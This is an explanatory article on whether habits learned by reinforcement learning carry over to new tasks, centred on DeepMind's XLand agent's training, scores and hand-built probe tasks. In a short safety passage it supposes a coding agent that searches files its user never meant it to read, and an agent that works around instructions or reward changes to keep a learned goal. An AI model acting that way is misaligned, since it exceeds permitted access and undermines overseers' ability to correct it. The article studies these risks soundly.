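# Do General Habits Learned by Reinforcement Learning Carry Over to New Tasks? From Game-World Agents to Language Models

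## Background: useful habits and unseen tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule rates the outcome, and a training algorithm makes well-rated behaviour more frequent. For years the method produced specialists. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, had to train separately on each game (DeepMind, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, 2021). DeepMind later trained two agents, the XLand agent in 2021 and the Adaptive Agent in 2023, across enormous numbers of generated game worlds. Both experimented and explored in games they had never seen. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the XLand agent's behaviours as "generally applicable, rather than optimal for any specific task".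 Such behaviour is commonly called heuristic. Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on varied tasks too. It is an open question whether those models learn general habits in a similar way, and whether they keep using them where the habits no longer help.

### How reward shapes a policy

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and its output is usually a probability for each possible action. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, an introductory course, defines a *reward* as a number that rates the situation at a given moment, an *episode* as one run at a task from start to finish, and the *return* as the total reward over the episode. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

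Suppose designers train an agent to fetch objects in simulated houses. The agent observes a camera view and a written goal, such as "hold the purple sphere". It can walk, turn, push doors and pick things up. Each episode lasts 100 steps, and the agent earns one point for every step on which it holds the right object. In most houses, the object is behind a closed door.

At the start the network acts almost at random. Now and then it blunders through a door, comes across the sphere and picks it up. The simplest training rule, which Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* sets out, then changes the weights θ like this:

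θ ← θ + α · R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here aₜ and sₜ are the action and situation at step t, π is the policy, R(τ) is the return of episode τ, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable in that situation, and the return scales the update. So a high-return episode raises the probability of everything the agent did in it, including a pointless spin in the hallway. Over thousands of episodes, the updates for spinning roughly cancel because spins occur as often in bad runs as in good ones, while the updates for opening doors add up because that happens mostly in good runs. Better algorithms reduce the noise, for instance by crediting an action only with reward that came after it, but they still follow the principle in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) of making actions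 that lead to high future reward more probable and other actions less probable.

A behaviour can persist after it stops being useful. Suppose that opening a door takes five steps, and that the object is behind a door in 95 of 100 houses. A policy that never opens doors earns nothing in those 95 houses. A policy that always opens the nearest door loses five points in each of the other five, or a quarter of a point per episode on average. Training therefore gives a strong incentive to open doors but very little to notice when opening one is unnecessary. If no training house has the object in plain view, there is no incentive to learn to notice unnecessary doors.

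*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a well-known objection to saying that the agent "wants" reward. Its example is an agent that earns reward for picking up trash. The reward strengthens whatever routines were running at the time, such as recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away; in the essay's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The training rule above does not settle whether the finished agent also cares about reward.

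The same scheme applies to language models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that the model itself is the policy, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An episode might be one attempt at a programming problem, with a reward for passing the tests. Unlike the fetching agent, which starts with random movements, a language model has already learned to predict a great deal of human writing before it receives its first reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the basis of modern reasoning models, so what it reinforces matters for systems already in wide use.

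### A habit, a plan or a goal

Opening a door is an *instrumental behaviour*, meaning that it is useful as a means to something else. (Psychologists use "instrumental" more broadly, for any voluntary act that earns a reward.) Suppose the trained agent starts next to the purple sphere, in plain view, and walks a few steps to open a closed door. There are at least three possible explanations.

The opening may be a *habit*, meaning that the policy produces it because it was rewarded in training, without working out whether it will be rewarded now. The idea comes from animal psychology. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes habits as well-practised behaviours that cues trigger automatically, without any representation of the goal. In the standard test, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets is given an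 aversion to the pellets away from the lever. If it still presses for pellets it would refuse to eat, it is acting out of habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* summarises the computational version of the idea, in which the animal stores a long-run value for each action in each setting and chooses by those values rather than by its current needs.

The agent may instead be following a *plan* that it has worked out for this house. Perhaps its goal is now to have the sphere in the next room, and the way there is through the door. According to *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, a goal-directed system, which plans by looking ahead to outcomes, adapts at once when their value changes, while a habitual system first needs new experience of reward. Planned actions can also become habits. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming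 habits*, give the example of learning to drive, where people plan each manoeuvre at first and later change gear without thinking.

The last possibility is that open doors have become a *goal*, which the agent now values for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difference with a person, Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice fits both explanations, and an assistant that guesses wrong will either cook food she dislikes or fail to look for a healthier ice cream.

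Three versions of the plain-view house pull the explanations apart, at least in part.

| Explanation | Useful: the sphere must end up in the next room | Useless: the door hides an empty cupboard | Costly: each opening loses ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Opens the door | Opens the door | Opens the door, until further training wears the habit away |
| Fresh plan | Opens the door | Has no reason to open it | Leaves it shut, if the agent can tell what opening costs |
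| Valued for itself | Opens the door | Opens the door, and perhaps others | Opens the door if the price is low enough |

Every row has the same entry in the "useful" column. If an agent succeeds on a new task by opening a door, we learn that door-opening carries over, but not why. Most demonstrations of general ability have this limitation, because researchers naturally pick tasks on which the ability helps. DeepMind acknowledged a related problem with the XLand agent, saying that intention was hard to pinpoint and that the behaviours often looked accidental even though they kept occurring.

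The useless door is better evidence but still weak. A planner with 90 steps to spare loses little by looking in the cupboard, and looking is sensible if it is unsure that this is the right sphere. The door with a penalty for opening it best distinguishes a plan from a habit or a goal, provided the agent has some way of knowing the penalty. Two further tests can tell a habit from a goal. One is to raise the penalty gradually. An agent that values open doors should stop opening them at some point, while a pure habit should persist until training changes it. The other is to lock the door and leave a key in another room. An agent that values the open door has good reason to fetch the key, but a habit is tied to its cue and familiar movements, so there is no reason to expect it to produce that detour.

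Real behaviour may well combine planning and habit. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* models a person's choice as a weighted average of two values, one from planning and one from stored habit. In this model, habit can lead a smoker who has sincerely decided to quit to reach for the packet anyway. A similar agent would open the door that lowers its reward less often than the useful one, but more often than it should. Psychologists also tend to equate habit with "model-free" learning, which stores the values of actions, and planning with "model-based" learning, which predicts their consequences. This may not hold for neural networks, because a model-free training algorithm can in principle produce a network that does some predicting as it runs. Knowing that the algorithm is model-free therefore isn't enough to tell whether the network is planning or acting from habit.

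Marklund and colleagues show that treating a means as an end can do great harm in some environments. Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth a large number M. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and afterwards it returns to the common state and stays there for a long time. The best policy repeats this cycle. Now suppose the reward function wrongly credits the stepping stone with M/20. An agent that stays there forever collects M/20 at every step, more than it would average by visiting the goal occasionally, so the policy that maximises the faulty reward never reaches the goal. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly conflating means and ends has this effect when M is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough. Because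 the theorem assumes an error in the reward function, it is not evidence that an agent with a *correct* reward function comes to value its stepping stones.

The worry for AI safety is that such tendencies spread. Gathering information, keeping options open and looking for the rule that decides the score help in many training tasks, so a developer who trains a model on thousands of tasks may reward them thousands of times. A coding agent that has learned to look for the tests before writing code could go on to search files that its user never meant it to read. *What goals will AIs have?*, an essay that accompanies a scenario in which human-level systems are trained with vast amounts of reinforcement learning on diverse tasks, reviews hypotheses about the goals those systems would develop. The remedy depends on the explanation. If the agent opens doors out of habit, further training in houses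 where doors do not matter should wear the habit down. If it opens them as part of a plan, it needs only a clear instruction or a changed reward. If it has come to value open doors, it might look for ways around both.

### Five grades of "unseen"

When a behaviour appears in a new task, its significance depends on how new the task is. Game-world agents mostly train on tasks made by *procedural generation*, in which an algorithm creates very many different worlds or sets of rules. The *training distribution* is the range of tasks that training draws from and how often each is drawn. Researchers exclude *held-out* tasks from training and use them only for testing. *Zero-shot* performance is how well the agent does on its first attempt at a held-out task, with no practice on it and no further training. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and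 colleagues (2021) observe that much research had tested agents in the exact environment they trained in, and that the resulting policies often failed when only the random seed changed. They treat generalisation as a class of problems. For the question of habits, it is useful to distinguish five grades of generalisation.

The mildest grade is *a new instance from the same generator*, such as another house with a different floor plan and the sphere somewhere else. In Procgen, a widely used set of generated video games, agents train on 200 fixed levels of a game and are then tested on the full range of levels. This grade of test reveals almost nothing about habits. If 95 per cent of the test houses also hide the object behind a door, an agent that opens doors by reflex scores almost as well as one that thinks. The usual measure, the generalisation gap (average return on the training tasks minus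 average return on the test tasks), will be close to zero for both. As Kirk and colleagues point out, it is also close to zero for an agent that acts at random.

The next kind of unseen task is *a new game built from familiar parts*. For example, an agent that has learned to hold spheres and to stand near cubes must now hold a sphere while standing near a cube. Kirk and colleagues give the example of stacking blocks. A policy that has mastered the basics may or may not cope with new arrangements, taller stacks or blocks of a new colour, and each of these is a separate ability.

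*A hand-built task* is one that a person designs, often as a *probe task* to reveal a particular behaviour. The plain-view house is a probe for needless door-opening. A hand-built task may be close to training or far from it. Stooke and colleagues report that many of the 42 hand-built tasks for the XLand agent were either "out-of-distribution" or posed challenges that would rarely appear in a sample of the automatically generated evaluation tasks. For a question about habits, however, what matters is how often the case came up in training. If five training houses in a hundred have the object in plain view, reward has already discouraged needless door-opening, though weakly. If none do, the probe belongs to the next grade.

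That grade is a situation the generator could never produce. For example, its code may always put a closed door between the agent and the object, or may never create a door that takes away points. Training then includes no examples of the case, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how the network extends what it learned elsewhere. The three explanations are easiest to tell apart in these situations, but creating them takes deliberate control. Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone, because the experimenter cannot vary one factor while holding the rest fixed. They recommend combining procedural generation with factors that can be set by hand.

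The widest gap is *a different domain altogether*. The standard case is a robot that trains in simulation and then works in a real building. For the fetching agent, it might be a search through folders on a computer, where opening a folder is only analogous to opening a door. *Transfer*, when a behaviour appears in tasks the agent did not train on, would be most striking here, but animal research gives a reason not to assume it will happen. Bouton reports that habits depend on their surroundings more than goal-directed actions do, and that a rat's habitual lever-pressing weakens when experimenters move it to a different box. If neural networks resemble rats in this respect, habits should be among the first behaviours to disappear in a new domain, and a behaviour that survives the move is more likely to be a plan.

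## How the XLand agent was trained and scored on unseen games

XLand is the 3D environment in which DeepMind trained its 2021 agent. It resembles the simulated houses in the fetching example, but the goal changes from one game to the next, and other players may help, compete or get in the way. A *task* combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. How to interpret the agent's behaviour on new tasks depends on what the training tasks had in common and what the training rewarded.

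### Worlds, objects and players

A world is a walled rectangle of floors at up to six heights, with ramps between some of them. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse lays it out one grid square at a time, choosing a tile for a square and then limiting the remaining squares to tiles that would connect. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The generator then scatters movable objects in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). A physics engine moves them, so a sphere on a slope rolls away.

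Random layouts are often easy to cross, so the researchers evolved harder ones. They trained a separate agent with one fixed goal, to be near a yellow cube, and repeatedly mutated its worlds. They kept a mutated world only if the agent reached the cube in at least one but fewer than half of 100 attempts. As this agent improved, the worlds they kept began to include long routes, forks, narrow paths and hidden cubes. The main agent's worlds came largely from this collection, so many of its tasks required searching.

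Up to three players share a world. Each can walk, turn, look up and down, and hold an object with a beam. Each also carries one of two gadgets. The freezing gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, and the target then reappears at its starting position. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. At every step the agent receives a small colour image from its own viewpoint, readings about its movement and anything it is holding, and its goal.

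### Goals, and a reward the agent never sees

The designers wrote goals in a small artificial language built from *predicates*, statements that are either true or false at a given moment. Predicates use four relations: being near something (within a metre), being on a floor of a certain colour, seeing something and holding something. Applying these relations to nine objects, two players ("me" and "opponent") and five floor colours gives 212 predicates. A goal can also require that a predicate be false. In the test games, a goal has up to three *options*, any one of which earns reward, and each option has up to three predicates that must all be true at once.

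The reward in state s is:

r(s) = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s) ]

Here φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if requirement j of option i is met in state s, and 0 otherwise. The minimum acts as AND, because a single unmet requirement makes it 0, and the maximum acts as OR.

An example goal is "hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow cube, OR have the black pyramid on the orange floor". At first, the agent is holding the sphere, the cube is far away, and the pyramid is on a grey floor. The first option gives min(1, 0) = 0 and the second gives 0, so the reward is max(0, 0) = 0. When the agent carries the sphere to the cube, the first option becomes min(1, 1) = 1 and the reward rises to 1. If another player then drops the pyramid on the orange floor, the reward stays at max(1, 1) = 1. An agent that reaches the cube after 200 steps and stays there with the sphere scores 700 out of a possible 900. During training, future rewards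 are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. This gives the agent a reason to reach the goal sooner.

The policy's input includes the goal but not the reward or the other players' goals, so it gets no signal when the goal is met. To stop at the right moment, the agent has to work out from its camera image that the purple sphere is close enough to the yellow cube. This makes its experimenting more interesting, because it cannot simply move objects around until it sees the reward go up.

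However, the researchers gave the network a lot of help with this. During training, part of it had to predict whether each predicate in the goal was currently true, and the training algorithm corrected its errors using the simulator's record. The agent therefore did not have to discover from reward alone what success looks like. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explainer on LessWrong, objects that this method "feels like cheating" and would be impossible with a much richer goal language.

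The network also has the OR structure built in. A module called GOAT, for "goal-attentive agent", estimates the return the agent could expect from pursuing each option alone until the end of the episode. If one option has a higher estimated return than the goal as a whole, the module shifts the agent's internal state towards that option. The design relies on the theorem that adding an option to a goal can never lower the best achievable return. When the agent switches options in the middle of a game, its behaviour is therefore partly a result of this design. The network receives the goal as a table of numerical codes, although DeepMind's announcement describes the goal as text, so the agent's performance is no evidence that it understands language.

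### Filtering the tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training. If the agent always fails, there is no success to reinforce, and if it always succeeds, there is little left to learn. Stooke and colleagues therefore tested every candidate task before using it. The current agent and a control policy that chose actions at random each played the task ten times. The task entered training only if it passed three filters. The researchers give example thresholds for these filters on the scale of 0 to 900.

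| Filter removes tasks that are | A task passes if | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | The agent seldom scores high | None of its ten runs exceeds 450 |
| Too hard | The agent reliably beats random action | All ten runs beat it by more than 2 points |
| Solvable by random action | Random action scores low on average | Its average is below 5 |

Suppose the goal is to hold the purple sphere. If the sphere lies at the agent's feet, the agent scores close to 900 and the task is too easy. If it lies on a platform the agent has never reached, the agent scores 0, no better than random action, and the task is too hard. If it lies around two corners and the agent scores between 40 and 300 in its runs, the task passes, until the agent scores above 450.

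The training distribution therefore changes as the agent learns, without anyone scheduling the changes. Over the five generations, the co-players became stronger and the games more competitive. Goals offered fewer options, and more predicates had to change before the agent received any reward.

The filters also affect which habits reward can correct. In the fetching example, once the agent had learned to walk up to an object and grab it, a filter against easy tasks would discard most of the houses with the object in plain view. Those are the houses that discourage needless door-opening. XLand's filters similarly favour tasks in which the agent has to go somewhere or change something, so it gets little practice at leaving things alone.

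Several agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds, which were adjusted by population-based training. Every 100 million steps, this procedure compared the agents' scores on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent did at least as well as another at several points of the score distribution, and better overall by more than one per cent, its weights and thresholds replaced the other's, with random changes to some of the thresholds. The comparison included the tasks on which an agent did worst, so an agent that became excellent at half the games but did very badly at the rest would tend to be replaced.

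### Did training reward exploration directly?

DeepMind repeated this process for five generations. Each generation after the first began with *distillation*, in which new agents learned to imitate the action probabilities of the best agent from the previous generation. Distillation lasted 4 billion steps, after which the new agents learned from reward alone. The best agents of earlier generations also joined the pool of co-players.

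The first two generations had an unusual objective, which Stooke and colleagues call *self reward-play*. It pays the agent for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again:

r′ₜ = | rₜ − rₜ₋₁ |

The new reward in self reward-play, r′, is 1 whenever the ordinary reward r has just switched on or off, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent picks up the purple sphere at step 200 and holds it to the end. It earns 700 points under the ordinary reward and 1 under self reward-play. If it instead alternates between holding the sphere and putting it down, switching every ten steps, it earns about 350 ordinary points and 70 under self reward-play. When the training algorithm credits an action, it also ignores everything after the next switch, so the agent learns to reach that switch as fast as it can.

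The researchers introduced self reward-play because the ordinary objective discourages the agent from changing its surroundings. An agent that cannot see its reward may already be in a rewarding state, so it risks losing reward by changing anything. Self reward-play removes that risk, and the researchers say it encourages exploration. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter calls it an "intrinsic reward", meaning a reward for a kind of activity rather than for success at the task itself.

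This matters because Stooke and colleagues describe the final agent's experimentation as "emergent", but its ancestors earned reward for repeatedly changing the state of the world, which is similar to experimentation. In those two generations, population-based training also encouraged this behaviour by favouring agents that earned at least one point in as many tasks as possible. The new agents then imitated their teacher only when the goal was not yet met, a method the researchers call "exploration distillation", so they copied the teacher's search for reward but not what it did afterwards.

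Other parts of the process encouraged exploration less directly. The filters kept supplying tasks slightly beyond the agent's current ability, which the LessWrong explainer compares to curiosity rewards in other systems. The bred worlds had objects hidden around corners. In both cases, exploration earned reward only by helping the agent reach its goal.

The experimentation can still reasonably be said to have emerged, because nobody specified how the agent should search. Self reward-play rewards only changes that make the goal true or false, so throwing unrelated objects about earns nothing. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward with no bonus for exploring, and imitation took up only about 2 per cent of the 200 billion steps that DeepMind reports for each final agent. So the exploring either helped the agent earn the ordinary reward, or was a habit that had outlived its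 usefulness and persisted because it reduced that reward too little for training to remove it.

Telling these apart would require training all five generations without self reward-play and checking whether the final agent still experimented. Stooke and colleagues removed self reward-play in a shorter experiment, but they measured how many tasks the agent scored on, not how it behaved. The Adaptive Agent is easier to interpret on this point, because *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that its teacher trained without such extra rewards.

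### Scores on held-out tasks

The main test set had 1,678 pairings of a world with a game. The agent played each pairing with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. Comparing raw scores across games would be misleading, because 300 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. The researchers therefore divided the agent's score by a reference score for each game. The reference is the highest score that can be secured by choosing at random from a fixed group of earlier agents, with the best possible odds, against the least favourable co-players from the same group. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium value.

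A normalised score of 100 per cent therefore means that the agent did as well as the best known mixture, which may itself be far from perfect. If the mixture scores 300 points in a game and the new agent scores 336, the new agent's normalised score is 112 per cent, even if an ideal player could score 800. The reference agents also set a fairly modest standard, since they included a player that never moved, one that acted at random, and others that had trained on simpler versions of the games.

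| Measure on the test set | Best agent after generation 2 | Final agent, generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all ("participation") | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The 10th percentile measures how the agent does on its weaker games. The final agent scored at least 82 per cent of the reference on nine tasks in ten. DeepMind's announcement gives slightly different figures of 94 per cent for participation and 110 per cent for the median.

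Participation is a generous measure, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The researchers examined the tasks where the final agent never scored and concluded that a human could not have scored on them either. Most of these tasks required the agent to make the other player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one task a rare physics bug had put the object out of reach. The agent earned some reward on every other test task. The researchers made this judgement after seeing the failures, but it is plausible, since a player cannot force another to pick something up.

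The table also gives some evidence about exploration. Participation had already reached 91 per cent after the two generations that trained on self reward-play. The next three generations added only four points of participation, but they raised the 10th-percentile score from 23 to 82 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect if the agent first learned from self reward-play to reach a rewarding state somewhere, and then learned from the ordinary reward to get there quickly and stay.

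The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, the full method had reached 84 per cent participation. Removing either the task filters or self reward-play reduced this significantly, and an agent with neither learned nothing useful. In a later experiment, modelled on the third generation, they compared 10th-percentile scores after 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with a fixed set of eight agents lowered the score by about 20 per cent, and also replacing the GOAT module with a simpler network lowered it by about a further 30 per cent. Removing the task filters alone lowered it by about 65 per cent, more than the other two changes combined. The agent evidently needed games matched to its current ability, not just a vast number of games. Starting new generations also helped. When the researchers left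 generation 4 running for as long as generation 5, the newer agents overtook it.

### How unseen were the test games?

To keep training and test separate, the researchers rejected any training world that matched a test world and any training game that matched a test game, even if they matched only after swapping colours. For example, if a test game set "hold the purple sphere" against "be near the black cube", no training game could set "hold the yellow sphere" against "be near the black cube".

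The agent also cannot simply have memorised solutions to its training tasks. A participant in the forum discussion *DeepMind generally capable agents emerge from open ended* cites an estimate that the network has about 3.5 million weights, roughly one for every task it trained on. A network that small has to reuse the same routines across many games.

Even so, the test set belongs to the two mildest of the five grades. Each task came from much the same generator as the training tasks and was usually a new game built from familiar parts, with the same relations, objects, controls and physics. Kirk and colleagues argue that when agents train on the full range of a generator and researchers hold out only a random sample, the test guards against memorising but shows little else about generalisation. A stricter test would remove a whole class of combinations from training, for instance by never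 asking the agent to hold one object while near another, and then test only on those. Kirk and colleagues also note that XLand is not open-source, so outside researchers could not easily run such a test. The co-players were the least familiar part of the test set, because the agent had met only the motionless and random ones in training.

Hide and seek shows how much of a held-out game can be familiar to the agent. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is to stay unseen. DeepMind kept this pairing out of training, but Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent did train on games in which its own goal was to see the other player while the other player had some goal other than hiding. An agent never receives its opponent's goal, so the seeker starts hide and seek with the same instruction it has had before. The new element is an opponent that runs away. Good play therefore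 shows that the agent can search for and follow an evasive opponent, but it does not show that the agent has grasped the rules of a new game.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, drew a similar boundary in the Alignment Newsletter, arguing that the agents had learned general strategies for a specific class of XLand games but not for solving problems in general. He predicted that they would fail at any goal outside the language of predicates, such as "move all the pyramids near each other", and in almost any environment other than XLand. Others in the forum discussion were more impressed. One argued that it is difficult for a trained network to move things around when it has no better idea, choose suitable objects to move, and stop as soon as something works. This commenter expected these strategies to help in other simulated worlds after some further training.

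The aggregate scores cannot settle that disagreement. For example, XLand's generator always connects the floors of its playable area, so looking for a ramp is a good strategy in every training and test world, whether the agent does it by reflex or after studying the layout. A better test is a hand-built world where the target is on a high floor and no ramp leads up to it.

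## What the XLand agent did on hand-built tasks

DeepMind's researchers built such a world, along with other probe tasks that the training generator would rarely or never produce. Stooke and colleagues describe three episodes on these tasks moment by moment. They also measured the agent's behaviour over many thousands of episodes in a few simple games and list the tasks on which it never scored. These measurements and failures are better evidence about habits than the three episodes, though the episodes are vivid.

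### A ramp where there was none

In the world without a ramp, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor. It first moved around a red block, apparently looking for a way up, and then threw objects about. After about five seconds, a slab it had thrown came to rest partly on the upper floor, and the agent fixed it in place with its freezing gadget. A moment later it had the pyramid in view, and it used the slab as a ramp to reach it.

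The researchers also tracked the agent's *value estimate*, its running prediction of how much reward it will collect from then on. The estimate rose sharply once the pyramid and the frozen slab were in view. Stooke and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent understood it had found a solution, but they are unsure what it was doing before that. It may have been throwing objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or as a heuristic for increasing "the entropy of the environment", that is, moving things around when it does not know what to do.

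A more generous reading is that the agent set out to build a ramp. The timing counts somewhat against this. An agent planning a ramp should expect more reward as soon as the slab lands in the right place, but the reported jump in expected reward came only after the agent had frozen the slab and seen the pyramid. But freezing the slab was the right move, and the agent made it before the jump, so moving objects around without a plan doesn't explain it well either, unless the agent tends to freeze whatever it has just thrown. Counting how often it froze slabs that had landed in useless places would help settle this, but the researchers report no such count.

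The success was probably not a fluke. DeepMind published three clips in which the same agents reach the pyramid in different ways, and the agent's score on a tool-use task improved over the last generation's training. But DeepMind chose the clips, so the trick could work every time or only once in fifty attempts. DeepMind describes the behavior as "glimpses of tool use". Even a high success rate would not show a habit, because throwing objects about was useful in this world. To test for a habit, researchers would need to count how often the agent throws things when there is a ramp in plain view.

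### Shuffling cubes until the goal holds

The best example of experimentation is a puzzle in a large open room with only three cubes within reach. The agent had to get the black and yellow cubes each near the purple one, but not near each other. The solution is to line up the cubes with the purple one in the middle. The logic is easy, since the three requirements can be true or false in only eight combinations, one of which wins. Arranging the cubes is much harder, because only a tiny share of their possible positions satisfies the goal.

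The agent first brought the cubes together. At around ten seconds, the yellow and black cubes were too close to each other, and the agent looked over the scene and moved them again. It kept moving the cubes and checking the result for a few dozen seconds. About 50 seconds into the two-minute episode, it arrived by chance at an arrangement that satisfied the goal, inspected it, and left the cubes alone.

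Stooke and colleagues suggest that this is the agent's general fallback when it cannot solve a task through understanding. It plays with the objects and checks by eye whether it has succeeded. A participant in the LessWrong thread *DeepMind* was less impressed and described the agent as trying vaguely relevant things at random until one works. They added that recognising the goal is the easier half of the job, apart from turning a camera image into a 3D model, because ordinary hand-written code already does it to compute the environment's reward.

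If the agent was experimenting rather than shuffling cubes at random, we would expect it to learn from its failures. A person who saw the black and yellow cubes too close together would probably put the purple one between them next. The agent took about another 40 seconds, or 300 steps. This suggests it learned little from the failed arrangement, although some of the delay could be due to the difficulty of moving cubes precisely with a beam.

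The stopping is more informative than the shuffling, because a habit of moving objects regardless of the situation would have broken up the winning arrangement. This agent's shuffling depended on whether the goal was met, as we would expect from training that gave a point for every step in a rewarding state. Oddly, the value estimate stayed low even after the agent stopped. The estimate had changed along with the behaviour in the ramp episode but did not do so here, so it is not a reliable guide to what the agent has recognised.

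The evidence that the network registers success is better. The researchers recorded its internal activity at 180,000 moments in test games and fitted a Kohonen network to the recordings. This is a map of 900 points, each standing for a cluster of similar activity, and the fitting uses no information about what was happening in the game. The clusters separated moments when the goal was met from moments when it was not, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They also picked out the moments when both the goal was met and the network's own predictions about the relevant predicates were correct. They did not show whether the network was right about every predicate in the goal, including those in options it was not pursuing. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent has a good but focused understanding of its situation.

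This finding matters because the agent never sees its reward, but it is less surprising given that training explicitly taught the network to predict the predicates in its goal. Finding a signal in the network also doesn't prove that the agent acts on it. Researchers could test this by altering the network's activity during the cube puzzle and checking whether the agent stopped too early or kept shuffling after reaching its goal.

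### Changing options and changing goals

In another episode, the agent had a goal with three options. One was to put the black pyramid on the orange floor, and another was to put it near a yellow sphere, which started out of sight behind the agent. The agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the orange floor. About two and a half seconds in, it saw the sphere. Its value estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, followed by its estimate for the whole goal. The agent then carried the pyramid to the sphere instead and stayed close, with both objects in view.

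Stooke and colleagues say this switch hints at "intentional decisions about which options to satisfy". The explainer *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* finds it "much, much less impressive", because the GOAT module is designed to favour the better option.

Training also penalised the network whenever its estimate for the whole goal fell below its estimate for one of the options. The finished agent's estimates satisfied this rule about 90 per cent of the time, so the neat switch from one estimate to another is largely what the designers trained it to produce.

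We also cannot tell from the value estimates whether the agent was planning, because an estimate predicts how much reward will come but not the steps that lead to it. The agent could have learned that holding a pyramid with a suitable sphere in view usually leads to reward soon, and acted on that without working out a route. The computational theory of habit describes habitual behaviour as choosing by stored values in this way.

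In a larger test, the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened during training. They took 500 tasks from the test set, each with a single predicate as its goal and co-players that did not move, and ran the agent for 1,350 steps instead of 900. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, which were not scored, and a different goal for the remaining 900, which were. For comparison, they ran the same games but wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun. The agent scored almost the same with and without the wipe.

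This resembles the devaluation test for rats. An agent that kept pursuing its old goal out of habit would have scored worse than one with no memory of that goal, and the XLand agent did not. The goal enters the agent's network only after the part that stores memories, so the memory has no direct record of what the agent was trying to do. Stooke and colleagues say this arrangement is arguably why the agent reacts so easily to a new goal.

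After 450 steps in a world, an agent with its memory intact should know where some of the objects are, which should give it a head start. Since the scores were equal, either the agent had learned little that was useful, or something left over from the old goal cancelled the advantage. The test also cannot detect habits that serve every goal, such as wandering or picking things up, because the agent would show them equally in both conditions.

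### Dealing with other players

Some of the agent's most habit-like behaviour involves other players. According to Stooke and colleagues, the agent seeks out another player to see what that player is doing, whatever its own goal, and tags a player holding an object relevant to its goal, whatever that player intends. If the agent needs the purple sphere on the orange floor and another player is already carrying it there, tagging that player takes a helper out of play. This would be close to the door that does harm in the fetching example, but the researchers do not report how often the agent tags a helper or what it loses by doing so.

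A milder example is a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, in which players earn reward for holding a coloured sphere unless the opponent holds the colour that beats it. The opponent always goes for the yellow sphere, which beats black and loses to purple. The best fourth-generation agent tended to pick up a sphere at random, and it earned nothing when it chose black. The final agent saw the opponent holding the yellow sphere, stole it and kept it. Neither agent deliberately went for purple. Taking what the opponent has works in many XLand games, and it earned reward here too, although the agent would have faced less competition for the purple sphere.

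For a more systematic test, the researchers saved 13 copies (checkpoints) of the final generation's agent, one after every 10 billion training steps. They paired each checkpoint with all 13, including itself, for a total of 169 match-ups. The checkpoints had never trained against one another.

In hide and seek, tested with one episode per match-up in each of 1,000 worlds, later checkpoints were better at both hiding and seeking. The two skills improved alternately. Since hide and seek was not in training, the researchers think the agent learned these skills in other games. This is good evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show that a habit persists when it is no longer useful, because the game rewards following an opponent or running away from one.

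### Does the agent avoid conflict out of habit?

In the conflict game, one player earns reward when either the purple or the yellow sphere is on the orange floor. The other earns reward when the yellow sphere is on the grey floor. The first player starts equally far from both spheres and can see all the target floors, so the only apparent reason to choose purple is to stay out of the other player's way. Later checkpoints chose purple more often, but on average this did not necessarily raise their return. When checkpoints played copies of themselves, scores stayed about the same throughout training.

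One interpretation is that the agent carried a habit beyond the games where it was useful. Fighting over an object presumably reduced its reward in the competitive games of late training, so the agent may have learned to leave contested objects alone and kept doing so here, even though it gained nothing by it.

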